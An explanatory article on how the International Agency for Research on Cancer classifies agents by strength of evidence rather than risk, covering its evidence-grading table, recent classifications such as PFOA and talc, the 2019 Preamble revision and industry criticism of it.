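# IARC's cancer hazard classification and the confusion of hazard with risk

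## What IARC does, and what hazard and risk mean

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, based in Lyon, France. Since 1971 it has brought together panels of independent scientists to review whether particular chemicals, foods, viruses, jobs and habits can cause cancer in people, and to sort each of them into a group. The top group, Group 1, is labeled "carcinogenic to humans" and includes both tobacco smoking and processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages. Cancer from smoking kills many times more people than cancer from processed meat, but the two share a group because IARC sorts by how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not by how much cancer it causes.

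Readers still often mistake the groups for a scale of danger. Scientists disagree about how much the scheme itself causes this confusion and whether IARC should change it.

### Origins and remit

Soon after its founding in 1965, IARC began to receive frequent requests for advice on which chemicals cause cancer, including requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. IARC (2019) describes this history in the Preamble to its Monographs, which sets the programme's procedures and classification rules. In 1970 an IARC advisory committee recommended that experts prepare a compendium on carcinogenic chemicals. The next year the agency's Governing Council resolved that IARC should produce "monographs on the evaluation of carcinogenic risk of chemicals to man", and those words became the title of the series. The word "risk" stayed in the title for nearly half a century, although the classifications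 did not measure risk. IARC replaced it with "hazards" in 2019.

Lorenzo Tomatis, later IARC's second director, founded the programme, according to IARC's *Tumour site concordance and mechanisms of carcinogenesis*. Its first meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 1971 (IARC, 2023). The experts soon expanded their work from chemicals to include complex mixtures, occupational exposures, radiation, infections and medicines. IARC therefore uses "agent" to mean any chemical, physical or biological entity, as well as any exposure circumstance, such as working as a painter.

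Each published review is called a Monograph. A Working Group of invited scientists writes it and decides the classification. The members know the subject, have no conflict of interest and serve as individuals, not as delegates of a government or a company. They meet for about eight days and try to reach consensus, by which IARC means broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

National and international health authorities use the Monographs to inform risk assessments, decide on preventive measures and motivate cancer control programmes. The Monographs make no recommendations on regulation or legislation, because the options for preventing cancer vary from place to place and depend on national priorities and other factors besides the science. This position is in some tension with IARC's statement that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly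 or through a risk assessment. IARC evidently expects a classification to lead to action, but leaves governments to decide who should act and how.

There are four groups. IARC's online database, in its version of 23 July 2026, gives these totals:

| Group | Label | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 |
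| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | 498 |

That makes 1,060 agents, a little under half of them in Group 3. Placement in Group 3 often means that the research has large gaps, and it does not establish that an agent is safe. IARC picks agents that people may encounter and for which there is already some evidence to assess, so the list is heavily weighted towards suspected carcinogens. The other three rows therefore don't imply that half of all things cause cancer.

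Group 1, the top group, grows slowly. In 2023, IARC listed 126 agents in the group. In its July newsletter, IARC (2026) counted 24 agents added since the programme re-evaluated the whole group in 2008–2009.

### The two definitions

IARC calls the distinction between hazard and risk fundamental. The Preamble defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer". A cancer risk is an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur, given some level of exposure to a hazard. Exposure means how much of the agent people encounter, how often and for how long.

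In practice, a risk has to be stated for a particular dose, while a hazard does not. "Tobacco smoke can cause cancer" is a complete statement, but "the risk of cancer from tobacco smoke" is incomplete until someone specifies how many cigarettes a day and for how many years. In many other fields, definitions of risk also include the severity of the harm. IARC's definition covers only cancer, so severity is mostly left out, although cancers differ a good deal in how often they kill.

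Risk is often described as hazard plus exposure. BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC*, a summary from a Belgian research group on electromagnetic fields, describes risk roughly as arising when both a hazard and exposure to it are present. This is reasonable, but it leaves out potency, which is how much harm a given dose does. Even if people take in the same amount of two hazardous agents, one may cause far more cancer than the other.

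### Four questions inside one word

So the word "carcinogenic" runs together at least four questions:

1. Can the agent cause cancer at all? (hazard)
2. How sure are researchers that it can? (strength of evidence)
3. How much cancer does a given dose cause? (potency)
4. How likely is cancer at the exposure that some particular person or population has? (risk)

Whether an agent is a cancer hazard is a yes-or-no fact about the agent, regardless of whether anyone has studied it. Strength of evidence, potency and risk all come in degrees. IARC orders its groups "carcinogenic", "probably carcinogenic" and "possibly carcinogenic" by strength of evidence only, but readers can easily mistake this for an order of potency or risk. IARC writes in the Preamble that "probably" and "possibly" "have no quantitative significance", and that the categories do not refer to the risk from particular exposures.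 The phrase "strong mechanistic evidence" describes studies of how an agent acts on cells and tissues, and IARC notes that "strong" does not refer to potency.

An agent's IARC group depends on the strength of the evidence that it can cause cancer, not on the size of the risk. According to IARC, the evidence has strengthened for several Group 2A agents on its priority list for 2025–2029, and a future Working Group could move them to Group 1. That move would not put anyone exposed to them in more danger, because the agents and the exposures would be the same and only the evidence would have improved. If a government banned one of these agents and exposure fell almost to nothing, the risk would fall too, but the agent would stay in the same group.

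Three bodies of evidence determine an agent's group: studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and studies of mechanism. Exposure is not one of them, although Working Groups describe it in every Monograph and IARC considers it when choosing what to review. In June 2026, for example, a Working Group considered BBzP, DBP and DINP, three plasticizers (chemicals that make PVC flexible). Studies that measure chemicals in the human body show that practically everyone is exposed to them, but this did not raise their classification. The Working Group put all three in Group 2B, the lower of the two middle groups, because the evidence on cancer in humans was inadequate, although the mechanistic evidence was strong and the animal evidence was sufficient for two of the three.

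Cannabis smoking is a more familiar case. In December 2026, after the July totals above, IARC announced that it had classified it in Group 2A. The Working Group based this on limited evidence in humans for one kind of testicular tumour and strong evidence on mechanism, according to Europa Press' *La OMS considera que fumar cannabis es probablemente cancerígeno*. The same article reports that between 1% and about 30% of adults, depending on the country, had used cannabis in the past year, and that in nearly all countries more than 70% of users smoke it. The classification does not give a smoker's chance of cancer, as the news agency dpa pointed out in a report that Rhein-Zeitung published as *Risiko für Hodenkrebs*. The report also lists other members of Group 2A, including the weedkiller glyphosate, night shift work, red meat and smoke from wood fires. IARC has not said that these are equally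 dangerous, and there is no reason to expect them to be.

Cannabis smoked with tobacco is in Group 1, because all tobacco smoking is. Adding tobacco to a joint therefore changes its label from "probably carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic". The tobacco very likely does add to the danger, but the label changes because the evidence about tobacco is firmer. A smoker cannot learn from the label how much danger the tobacco adds.

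Some journalists correctly distinguish the two scales. Miyara (2026) explains in the headline of *El camino para clasificar un carcinógeno*, a feature for the newspaper La Voz de Galicia, that the categories reflect how solid the evidence is, not the size of the risk.

Group 1 settles the hazard question in the sense that the agent can cause at least one type of cancer in humans. Most agents are placed there on "sufficient" evidence in humans, which means that researchers have established a causal link and ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding is the distortion that arises when exposed people also differ from others in some other way that affects their risk, as when heavy drinkers also smoke.) Because one type of cancer is enough, the evidence for other types may be weaker. Solar radiation is in Group 1, but IARC's *Classifications by cancer site*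 (2026) lists only limited evidence that it causes cancer of the lip. Below Group 1, the hazard question is still open. An agent in Group 2B may or may not be able to cause cancer in humans, and the Working Group has recorded how far the studies go towards showing that it can.

People close to IARC sometimes blur the distinction between hazard and strength of evidence. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), who include IARC scientists and outside experts, explained the latest revision of the Preamble in *The IARC Monographs*. They write that "hazard" refers to "the strength of the evidence that an agent is a carcinogen", whereas the Preamble defines a hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer. Their wording makes hazard a property of the scientific literature, so a carcinogen that no one had studied would not be a hazard, and it would become a greater one as evidence that it causes cancer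 was published.

This is probably loose shorthand, since the same article describes the Monographs as a resource for identifying agents that can cause cancer, which is the ordinary sense of "hazard". But it matters a little, because if "hazard" can mean strength of evidence, then "a greater hazard" can mean "a better-documented one", and most people will take it to mean something more dangerous. It is safer to use "hazard" for the capacity to cause cancer and "strength of evidence" for how well the studies support it.

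### From hazard to risk

Anyone who wants an actual figure for risk has to do a risk assessment, which conventionally has four steps.

*Hazard identification* evaluates whether the agent can cause the harm. *Dose-response analysis* examines how the frequency of the harm changes with the dose, and so takes potency into account. *Exposure assessment* measures or estimates how much of the agent people are exposed to. *Risk characterization* combines these results to estimate how likely the harm is in a given population, and describes the uncertainty in that estimate.

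IARC does the first step and small parts of the next two. Besides describing exposure, a Working Group may summarize how cancer rates changed with exposure within the range that the human studies covered. It may not extrapolate beyond that range, whether to lower exposures or from animals to people, and it does not review other agencies' risk estimates. These limits matter because much of the evidence on carcinogens comes from people exposed at work, who often take in much more of an agent than the public does. IARC reports that studies of people with occupational or environmental exposure provided key evidence for most of the new Group 1 classifications. Estimating consumers' risk from workers' risk requires extrapolation, which the Working Group leaves to others.

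Even a finished risk estimate can mislead, depending on how it is expressed. *Relative risk* is the ratio of the risk in exposed people to the risk in unexposed people. *Absolute risk* is the chance of the outcome in a group. In an invented example, agent A doubles the lifetime risk of a rare cancer, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and agent B raises the lifetime risk of a common cancer by a fifth, from 5 in 100 to 6 in 100. The relative risk is 2 for A and 1.2 for B, so A sounds much worse. But A causes one extra case per 100,000 people exposed, and B causes 1,000.

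Both agents could end up in Group 1, because the criterion for sufficient evidence sets no minimum size for the effect, but they might not get there at the same time. Small relative increases are generally hard to establish, since modest bias or confounding can produce a difference of a fifth even when the agent has no effect. If the studies of A were large enough to detect a doubling of such a rare cancer, A could be in Group 1 while B stayed in Group 2A for years, even though B caused a thousand times as many cases per person exposed. An agent in a higher group can therefore do either more or less harm than one in a lower group.

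The number of deaths a carcinogen causes also depends on how many people are exposed to it. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, and hundreds of millions of people smoke. A weak carcinogen in a popular food can kill more people than a potent one that only a few factory workers handle, and both could be in Group 1 along with smoking.

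## How an agent is assigned to a group

Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), a Working Group grades the human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately and then uses a table to combine the grades. Grading the evidence takes a good deal of expert judgment, much more than combining the grades does. In exceptional cases, the Working Group can depart from the table if it explains why.

### Choosing the agents and the experts

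About every five years since 1984, IARC has convened an Advisory Group to recommend agents for review. IARC asks scientists and government agencies worldwide for nominations, and since 2003 it has also asked the public. The latest Advisory Group met in March 2024 and considered more than 200 candidates. For each volume of the Monographs, IARC chooses from the recommended agents, taking into account the amount of available research and public health priorities. It can add an agent that wasn't recommended if a new hazard seems to be emerging or an old classification urgently needs to be reviewed again.

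IARC can review the same agent several times. It placed PFOA, an industrial chemical, in Group 2B in 2014. In 2019 an Advisory Group gave PFOA high priority for another review, largely because of new animal and mechanistic evidence, according to the IARC volume that followed.

About a year before a meeting, IARC announces the agents to be reviewed and calls for data and experts. Every volume has its own Working Group. IARC looks for people who know the subject or the methods, and most of them have published research on the agents or on cancer. Before inviting anyone, it has them fill in a World Health Organization form listing their financial interests, jobs, consulting (including paid work as an expert witness), research funding and public statements on the subject. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the names and a summary of the declared interests, so that outsiders can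 report anything the experts left out.

Only Working Group members evaluate the evidence, but other people may attend the meeting. Invited Specialists have important knowledge but also a conflict of interest. They may help write the section on exposure, but not the sections on cancer, and they take no part in the evaluations. Observers and representatives of health agencies may speak only at set times. IARC staff search the literature and organize the meeting, and during the evaluations they may only clarify or interpret the Preamble.

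Ties to litigation or industry can limit a person's role at a meeting. Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, who had given expert opinion for plaintiffs in cases about exposure to PFOA, attended the 2023 meeting on PFOA as an Invited Specialist, according to its published summary, *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* (Zahm, Bonde and colleagues, 2023). A paid consultant to two industry groups observed the 2024 meeting on talc and acrylonitrile on their behalf, according to *Carcinogenicity of talc and acrylonitrile* (Stayner, Carreón-Valencia and colleagues, 2024).

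The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, thinks these rules are lopsided. In *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks*, it complains that IARC relegates experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status, although academics can also be biased, for instance by a desire for recognition or belief in a cause. IARC accepts some of this. Samet and colleagues discuss the danger of "careerism", in which a member promotes his or her own findings. To limit it, someone with no connection to a study must write or review its summary, and someone with no connection must lead the discussion of it. These rules stop members from assessing their own studies, but a scientist who has spent years arguing that an agent causes cancer, or that it doesn't, can still help decide its group.

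### The meeting

Before the meeting, IARC staff search the scientific databases and screen titles and abstracts. The Working Group's members then read the remaining studies in full and write drafts. They may use only studies that are published, accepted for publication or otherwise publicly available. Companies often submit studies of pesticides and medicines to regulators without publishing them, so IARC gives regulators, and companies through them, a chance to make such studies public. The Working Group considers these studies only if they contain enough detail to allow an independent check for quality and selective reporting.

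At the eight-day meeting in Lyon, the members begin in four subgroups, on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals and mechanism. Each subgroup revises its drafts, and all except the exposure subgroup propose a grade for their evidence. Exposure isn't graded because it doesn't count towards the classification. The whole Working Group then meets in a plenary session to revise and adopt the drafts and grades, after which the chair proposes a group for each agent. If consensus is in doubt, the chair may poll the members, and the published volume may describe the dissenting interpretations and how much support each had.

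IARC usually publishes a short summary within two to four weeks of the meeting, often in *The Lancet Oncology*, and aims to publish the full volume after about nine months. It doesn't release early drafts, saying they would misrepresent the final consensus.

The Council also complains that no outside scientists review a Monograph before publication. IARC replies that review is built into the process, since each draft passes from its writer to other members, then to a subgroup and then to the plenary. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) calls this more rigorous than the peer review of a typical journal article. It may well be more thorough, but it is not independent in the same way, because the people who review the draft also share responsibility for the result.

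### Grading the studies of humans and animals

IARC has four grades for the evidence from human studies. *Sufficient* evidence means that researchers have established a causal link. *Limited* evidence means that a causal link is credible but that chance, bias or confounding might still explain the association. *Inadequate* evidence can mean that there are no studies of people, only poor ones, or good ones that contradict each other.

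The remaining grade is *evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity*. It requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of exposures people are known to encounter and consistently find no increase in the cancers studied. This standard is hard to meet, partly because cancer sometimes appears more than 20 years after first exposure. IARC does not accept studies with much less than about 30 years between exposure and outcome as evidence that an agent does not cause cancer.

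The members grade the studies by judgment, without a formula. They ask whether the association is large, whether it appears in different populations, whether the exposure came before the disease, and whether the risk rises with exposure and falls when exposure stops. They almost always want more than one study in more than one population. They grade the evidence for each type of cancer separately, and the highest grade counts towards the agent's group.

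The grades for animal experiments have the same names but different definitions. Evidence is *sufficient* if the agent causes more malignant tumours, or more of a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in any of these situations:

- in two or more species
- in two or more independent studies of one species
- in both sexes of one species in a single well-conducted study

In exceptional cases, one study in one sex is enough if the tumours are very unusual in number, type, location or age of onset, or if they appear at many sites.

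Evidence from animals is *limited* if it suggests an effect but falls short of this standard. For example, only one experiment may have found an effect, or the tumours may all be benign. Evidence is also limited if the agent brings tumours on earlier, or causes more tumours in each animal, without increasing the number of animals that get them. Evidence is *inadequate* if there are no data or if the studies are too flawed to interpret. Animal studies can suggest a lack of carcinogenicity if well-conducted experiments in both sexes of at least two species find no effect.

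IARC relies on animal studies because most known human carcinogens adequately tested in animals have caused cancer in at least one species. IARC acknowledges that this doesn't prove that whatever causes cancer in animals also causes it in people, but it treats sufficient evidence in animals as a reason to suspect a human hazard unless there is good evidence that the animal result doesn't apply to humans.

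### Grading the evidence on mechanism

Mechanistic studies examine how an agent acts on the body, for example whether it damages DNA. The evidence is *strong* if the results are consistent in several different experimental systems and fit together overall. That usually requires a substantial number of studies in one or more mammalian species. Computer predictions from a chemical's structure, or tests on hamster cells in a dish, can add support but typically aren't enough on their own. The evidence is *limited* when the findings are suggestive but narrow or inconsistent, and *inadequate* when there are few data, serious doubts about the studies, or negative results.

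Strong evidence on mechanism can support three claims. One is that the agent belongs to a class of agents that act in the same way, at least one of which is already in Group 1 or 2A. Another is that tumours in animals arise through a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans, which counts against a classification. The most common claim is that the agent has some of the "key characteristics of carcinogens".

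These are ten properties that Smith and colleagues described in 2016, after IARC had reviewed all the agents then in Group 1:

1. It is electrophilic, meaning that it reacts readily with molecules such as DNA, or the body can turn it into something that does.
2. It is genotoxic, meaning that it damages DNA.
3. It alters DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
4. It causes epigenetic alterations, which change how genes are switched on and off without changing the DNA sequence.
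5. It causes oxidative stress, a harmful excess of reactive oxygen molecules.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
8. It changes the effects of receptors, for example by imitating a hormone.
9. It makes cells immortal, so that they can go on dividing indefinitely.
10. It alters how cells multiply, die or obtain nutrients.

A carcinogen need not have all ten key characteristics. Ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilize equipment, is in Group 1 and is known chiefly for being genotoxic. Cancer-causing viruses make cells immortal. Some carcinogenic drugs suppress the immune system, which is why doctors prescribe them.

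The source of the evidence also matters. Evidence from people who were exposed to the agent in their lives ("exposed humans") counts most, followed by evidence from human primary cells or tissues, which are samples taken from people rather than long-established laboratory cell lines. Evidence from "experimental systems", such as live rodents, counts least.

### Combining the grades

The table below lists every route into the four groups. It follows the Preamble's table and draws on the slightly plainer version that Samet and colleagues published. "Less than sufficient" means any lower grade, and "strong" refers to key characteristics unless the table states otherwise.

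| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanism | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in exposed humans | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only in human cells or experimental systems, or limited, or inadequate | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong from any source | 2A |
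| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, or limited, or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong from any source | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans | 2B |
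| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans | 3 |
| All other combinations | | | 3 |

The table has no column for dose, potency or the number of people exposed.

Sufficient evidence in humans puts an agent in Group 1 ("carcinogenic to humans"), whatever the other studies show. Without it, an agent can still reach Group 1 if there is sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans. The label therefore doesn't always mean that researchers have established an excess of cancer in people.

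Group 2A generally requires two kinds of evidence, at least one of them from people or human cells, while Group 2B requires only one. However, IARC can also place an agent in 2A solely because it belongs to a mechanistic class.

Limited evidence in humans is enough for Group 2B by itself, and for 2A in combination with other evidence, but limited evidence in animals has no more effect on the final group than no evidence at all. For this reason, the Advisory Group considered reducing the animal grades to "sufficient" and "less than sufficient". It kept the full set because it gives readers more information about the state of the evidence.

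### An invented agent

Suppose factory workers use a solvent to clean machine parts. At first there are no good studies of cancer in people, one experiment has found kidney tumours in male rats, and there are a few suggestive studies on mechanism. This evidence puts the solvent in Group 3. Each row of the next table changes only one of the three grades.

| New finding | Humans | Animals | Mechanism | Group |
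|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Inadequate | Limited | Limited | 3 |
| A second laboratory also finds malignant kidney tumours in rats | Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited | 2B |
| A consistent set of studies finds DNA damage in human primary cells | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells | 2A |
| Reviewers learn that a contaminant spoiled one of the rat experiments | Inadequate | Limited | Strong in human cells | 2B |
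| Studies find more kidney cancer among workers, but smoking might explain it | Limited | Limited | Strong in human cells | 2A |

If later studies of workers ruled out smoking and other explanations, the solvent would go to Group 1.

Suppose instead that, after the second rat experiment, researchers found no DNA damage in human cells and showed convincingly that the solvent causes kidney tumours in rats through a process that human kidneys lack. The animal evidence would still be sufficient, but the solvent would drop from 2B back to 3. If the inconclusive studies of workers then appeared, it would return to 2B rather than reach 2A, because the rat tumours would no longer support them. The solvent would drop to 3 only if the finding about mechanism covered the tumours that made the animal evidence sufficient. If the solvent also caused enough liver tumours, and these might be relevant to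 humans, it would stay in 2B.

### Decisions since 2019

PFOA and PFOS are long-lasting industrial chemicals that repel water and oil. Manufacturers have used both in products such as carpets and food packaging, and have also used PFOS in firefighting foams. Researchers have found both chemicals in people's blood worldwide. In November 2023 a Working Group of 30 scientists from 11 countries put PFOA in Group 1 and PFOS in Group 2B.

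IARC placed PFOA in Group 1 without sufficient evidence of cancer in humans. The human evidence was limited for one type of kidney cancer and for testicular cancer, as it had been in 2014. Among newer studies, one found an association between low-level exposure and kidney cancer, but the main analyses of two others did not.

PFOA's classification depended on the other two kinds of evidence. According to Zahm and colleagues, a well-conducted study found that PFOA caused tumours in rats of both sexes, including liver and pancreatic tumours in males and uterine cancer in females. The animal evidence was therefore sufficient. There was also strong evidence that PFOA has two of the key characteristics in exposed humans. Children whose mothers had more PFOA in their blood showed epigenetic differences, and people with higher exposure had weaker responses to vaccines and more infections, which are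 signs of a suppressed immune system.

The findings on mechanism were similar for PFOS and also included studies of exposed humans. But an equivalent increase in tumours appeared only in female rats. The human evidence was inadequate, and the animal evidence was limited because the increase was seen in one sex of one species in one study. A similar result in the livers of male rats would have made the animal evidence sufficient, and the table would then apparently have moved PFOS from "possibly carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic" (Group 1), skipping 2A. Any scheme with cut-offs will produce cases like this, but it is a good reason not to read much into the distance between two groups.

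A Working Group evaluated talc and acrylonitrile in June 2024. It placed acrylonitrile, which manufacturers use to make textile fibres, plastics and synthetic rubber, in Group 1 on the more familiar basis of evidence in humans. According to an IARC (2024) press release, there was sufficient evidence that acrylonitrile causes lung cancer, mainly from studies of workers who produced or used it, and limited evidence for bladder cancer.

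IARC put talc in Group 2A. The evidence that it causes cancer was limited in humans and sufficient in animals, and there was strong mechanistic evidence in human primary cells and experimental systems. The limited human evidence was for ovarian cancer, according to an IARC statement quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain (2024). Limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals are enough for 2A, so the mechanistic evidence wasn't necessary. If the mechanistic evidence had come from exposed humans, talc would have been in Group 1.

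Talc also shows how hard it can be to define an agent. Some talc deposits contain asbestos, a well-established carcinogen, so a study of people who used talc may partly be a study of people exposed to asbestos. In the full volume, IARC explains that researchers who know where the talc came from can estimate the likelihood of contamination from the geology of the mine. For many products, the origin is hard to trace. The experts have to account for this problem when they decide how far to trust the human studies, because the table they use afterwards cannot correct for it.

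In March 2026, a Working Group of 12 scientists from nine countries applied the table to three widely used industrial chemicals that had not been evaluated before. *Carcinogenicity of tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, butyraldehyde, and cumyl hydroperoxide* (Lachenmeier, Arrandale and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Tris(chloropropyl) phosphate (TCPP), a flame retardant in polyurethane foam, went into Group 2A because there was sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in human primary cells. Butyraldehyde also had sufficient evidence in animals, but its strong mechanistic evidence came from experimental systems, so it went into Group 2B. Cumyl hydroperoxide went into Group 2B on strong mechanistic evidence alone.

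### What Group 3, "possibly" and "probably" mean

Group 3, labelled "not classifiable", includes every agent that fits no other group, whatever the reason. Some of these agents have hardly been studied. Others have good studies that disagree, or cause tumours in rats by a mechanism that doesn't exist in people. A few may have been studied thoroughly without any sign of harm.

Coffee is a well-known member of Group 3. The World Cancer Research Fund, a charity that reviews research on diet and cancer, finds strong evidence that coffee protects against some cancers, but IARC considers the overall evidence inadequate for a conclusion. Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues (2026) describe both positions in *Mind the uncertainties*, a survey of what Swedes believe about causes of cancer. Taking Group 3 to mean "safe" would do no harm in the case of coffee, but it would have been a mistake for the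 imaginary solvent, which was in Group 3 only because nobody had yet done the studies.

If a Group 3 agent looks harmless, the Working Group may add a sentence describing it as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. The group number doesn't distinguish such agents from unstudied ones, so readers have to look for that sentence and read the evaluation.

"Probably" and "possibly" express IARC's relative confidence that an agent is a carcinogen, which is higher for Group 2A than for Group 2B. They are not odds, because no one at the meeting estimates a probability. The members grade each kind of evidence, and the grades determine the group. Group 2B includes agents with inconclusive evidence from people, agents that clearly cause cancer in animals, and agents with neither of these but strong evidence on mechanism. There is no reason to think that all three kinds turn out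 to be human carcinogens equally often.

In 2018 the Advisory Group considered replacing the terms "probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic. Other bodies use "presumed human carcinogen" and "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen", which sound less like percentages. The group decided against borrowing these terms because those bodies apply different criteria, and readers might assume that the categories match. It also worried about how new terms would translate into French and other languages. IARC kept the old terms, along with the disclaimer that they have no quantitative significance, which had been in the Preamble since 2006.

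### What changed in 2019

Most of these rules took their present form in January 2019, when IARC adopted a revision of its 2006 version. IARC had invited public comments for six months, and more than 30 people and organizations responded. An Advisory Group of 21 scientists then met in Lyon from 12 to 14 November 2018 and drafted the new text. IARC (2019) announced on 17 January that the revision was already in use.

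The 2019 text still seems to be in force, with no sign of a later amendment. Zahm and colleagues referred readers to it in their summary of the 2023 meeting, the decisions of 2024 and 2026 fit its table, and IARC listed the same four groups in its database in July 2026.

The most visible change was to the title, where "hazards" replaced "risks". Librarians had warned IARC that they might have to catalogue and shelve the later volumes as a separate series, but the Advisory Group thought an accurate title mattered more. It noted that the old title predated the modern distinction between hazard and risk, which the group traced to a 1983 report by the US National Research Council.

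The revision also merged Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", into Group 3. IARC gives two main reasons. It reviews only agents that people are exposed to and that are already under some suspicion, so there is almost always some evidence against them. And to show that an agent does *not* cause cancer, researchers would have to study every susceptible group, every kind of exposure and every type of cancer, which is nearly impossible in practice.

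The American Chemistry Council objects that IARC will now never conclude that an agent poses no hazard, however much evidence points that way. This slightly overstates the problem, since a Working Group can still add a sentence saying that an agent is well studied and shows no carcinogenic activity. But the Council has a point about what the public sees, because lists and headlines give the group and few have room for the extra sentence.

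Knowledge of the change has spread slowly. In a peer-reviewed paper of November 2026, almost eight years after the change, Brynskog and colleagues still list five groups, with Group 4 at the end. They also describe Group 1 as having strong evidence of carcinogenicity in humans, which doesn't fit PFOA, though they do tell readers that the groups don't measure the level of risk. Other readers can hardly be expected to know details that specialists in cancer prevention have missed.

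Some commenters wanted IARC to merge Groups 2A and 2B because they found the difference unclear. The Advisory Group declined because it thought that the evidence in the two groups differed too much, that a merger would make past decisions hard to interpret, and that national authorities would have to rework procedures that depend on the groups. Instead, it sharpened the rule that 2A generally needs two kinds of evidence and 2B only one.

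Classifications made before 2019 stay in force until IARC reviews the agent again. Under the earlier rules, a Working Group could place an agent in 2A on limited evidence in humans alone, which would now lead to 2B. Two agents with the same label may therefore have met different criteria, so the year of each classification matters when comparing them.

The revision expanded the role of mechanistic evidence most. Since 1982, IARC had allowed short-term tests for DNA damage to raise a classification, and in 1991 it added fuller rules for mechanistic evidence. Before the revision, a Working Group usually reached a preliminary classification from the human and animal studies, then considered whether the mechanistic evidence justified moving the agent up or down. Now it considers all three in a single step. The key characteristics also give every Working Group the same list of properties to search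 for, whereas the mechanistic topics covered could previously vary from one Monograph to the next.

The new rules make two further changes concerning the quality of human studies. First, members must explicitly consider a study's *informativeness*, which is its ability to find an association if there is one and to find none if there isn't. For example, a careful study that follows 200 workers for five years and finds no extra cancer may be free of bias, but it is too small and too short to detect most carcinogens, so its negative result means very little.

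Working Group members must also review how well the key studies measured exposure. Because cancer develops slowly, researchers often have to use job records, questionnaires or expert estimates to reconstruct what people breathed or ate decades ago. Errors in these reconstructions can make the association between an agent and cancer look stronger or weaker than it is. This review gives exposure a larger role in the process than before, but only for judging the quality of the research.

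### The dispute over key characteristics

The Council's main scientific objection is to the key characteristics. It argues that IARC counts biological activity in laboratory tests as evidence that an agent can cause cancer, and raises classifications on that basis, even though non-carcinogens show much the same patterns of activity. The practice predates the 2019 revision, and the Council accuses IARC of perpetuating it, but the revision made it more formal and prominent.

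Suppose scientists test 100 carcinogens and 100 harmless chemicals for some property, and find it in 90 of the carcinogens. If 60 of the harmless chemicals also have it, only 90 of the 150 positive results come from carcinogens, so a positive result raises the chance that a chemical is a carcinogen only from 50% to 60%. If just 10 of the harmless chemicals have it, a positive result raises the chance to 90%. The value of the test depends at least as much on the harmless chemicals as on the carcinogens, but Smith and colleagues drew up their list by looking at what known human carcinogens have in common.

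IARC acknowledges in its Preamble that non-carcinogens can also cause oxidative stress, and it tells Working Groups to interpret this characteristic with caution unless they find it together with other key characteristics. The Council claims that evidence supports similar warnings about other characteristics, but it doesn't specify which ones.

"Strong" evidence of key characteristics usually requires many consistent studies in mammals, so one positive test result is not enough. The Preamble notes that large automated screening programmes were designed to choose chemicals for further testing, not to identify hazards. Key characteristics alone can take an agent no higher than Group 2B, and a higher classification also requires limited evidence of cancer in humans or sufficient evidence in animals.

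The key characteristics were only part of the case for an agent such as PFOA, although without them PFOA would have been in Group 2A rather than Group 1. The objection is stronger against the classification of cumyl hydroperoxide, which depends entirely on mechanism. Even there, the Council would need to show that harmless chemicals often meet IARC's standard for strong evidence, not just that they often test positive. A study of this would be useful but hard to carry out, because it would need a good list of chemicals that don't cause cancer, and IARC itself says it is nearly impossible to be sure that any chemical doesn't.

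## The case for naming hazards without estimating risk

IARC deliberately leaves dose, potency and exposure out of its table. In the Preamble, IARC says it names cancer hazards even where the risk looks low because many people may be exposed at low levels, and exposure in many populations is undocumented. IARC's staff and outside defenders add that estimating risk at everyday doses requires extrapolation, that a hazard finding holds in every country while risk varies, and that governments that insist on a full risk assessment may act too late.

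### Small risks in large populations

Suppose a contaminant in a staple food raises each consumer's lifetime risk of cancer by 1 in 10,000. Few people would change their diet over that, but if 500 million people eat the food, it causes 50,000 cancers. Now suppose a solvent gives cancer to 1 in 20 of the 2,000 people who handle it. The solvent is 500 times as dangerous to an exposed person, but it causes only 100 cancers.

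| Invented agent | Added lifetime risk | People exposed | Extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace solvent | 1 in 20 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Food contaminant | 1 in 10,000 | 500 million | 50,000 |
| Food contaminant after a clean-up | 1 in 1 million | 500 million | 500 |

The last row uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's target for carcinogens, which is at most one additional cancer per million people over a lifetime, according to *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*.

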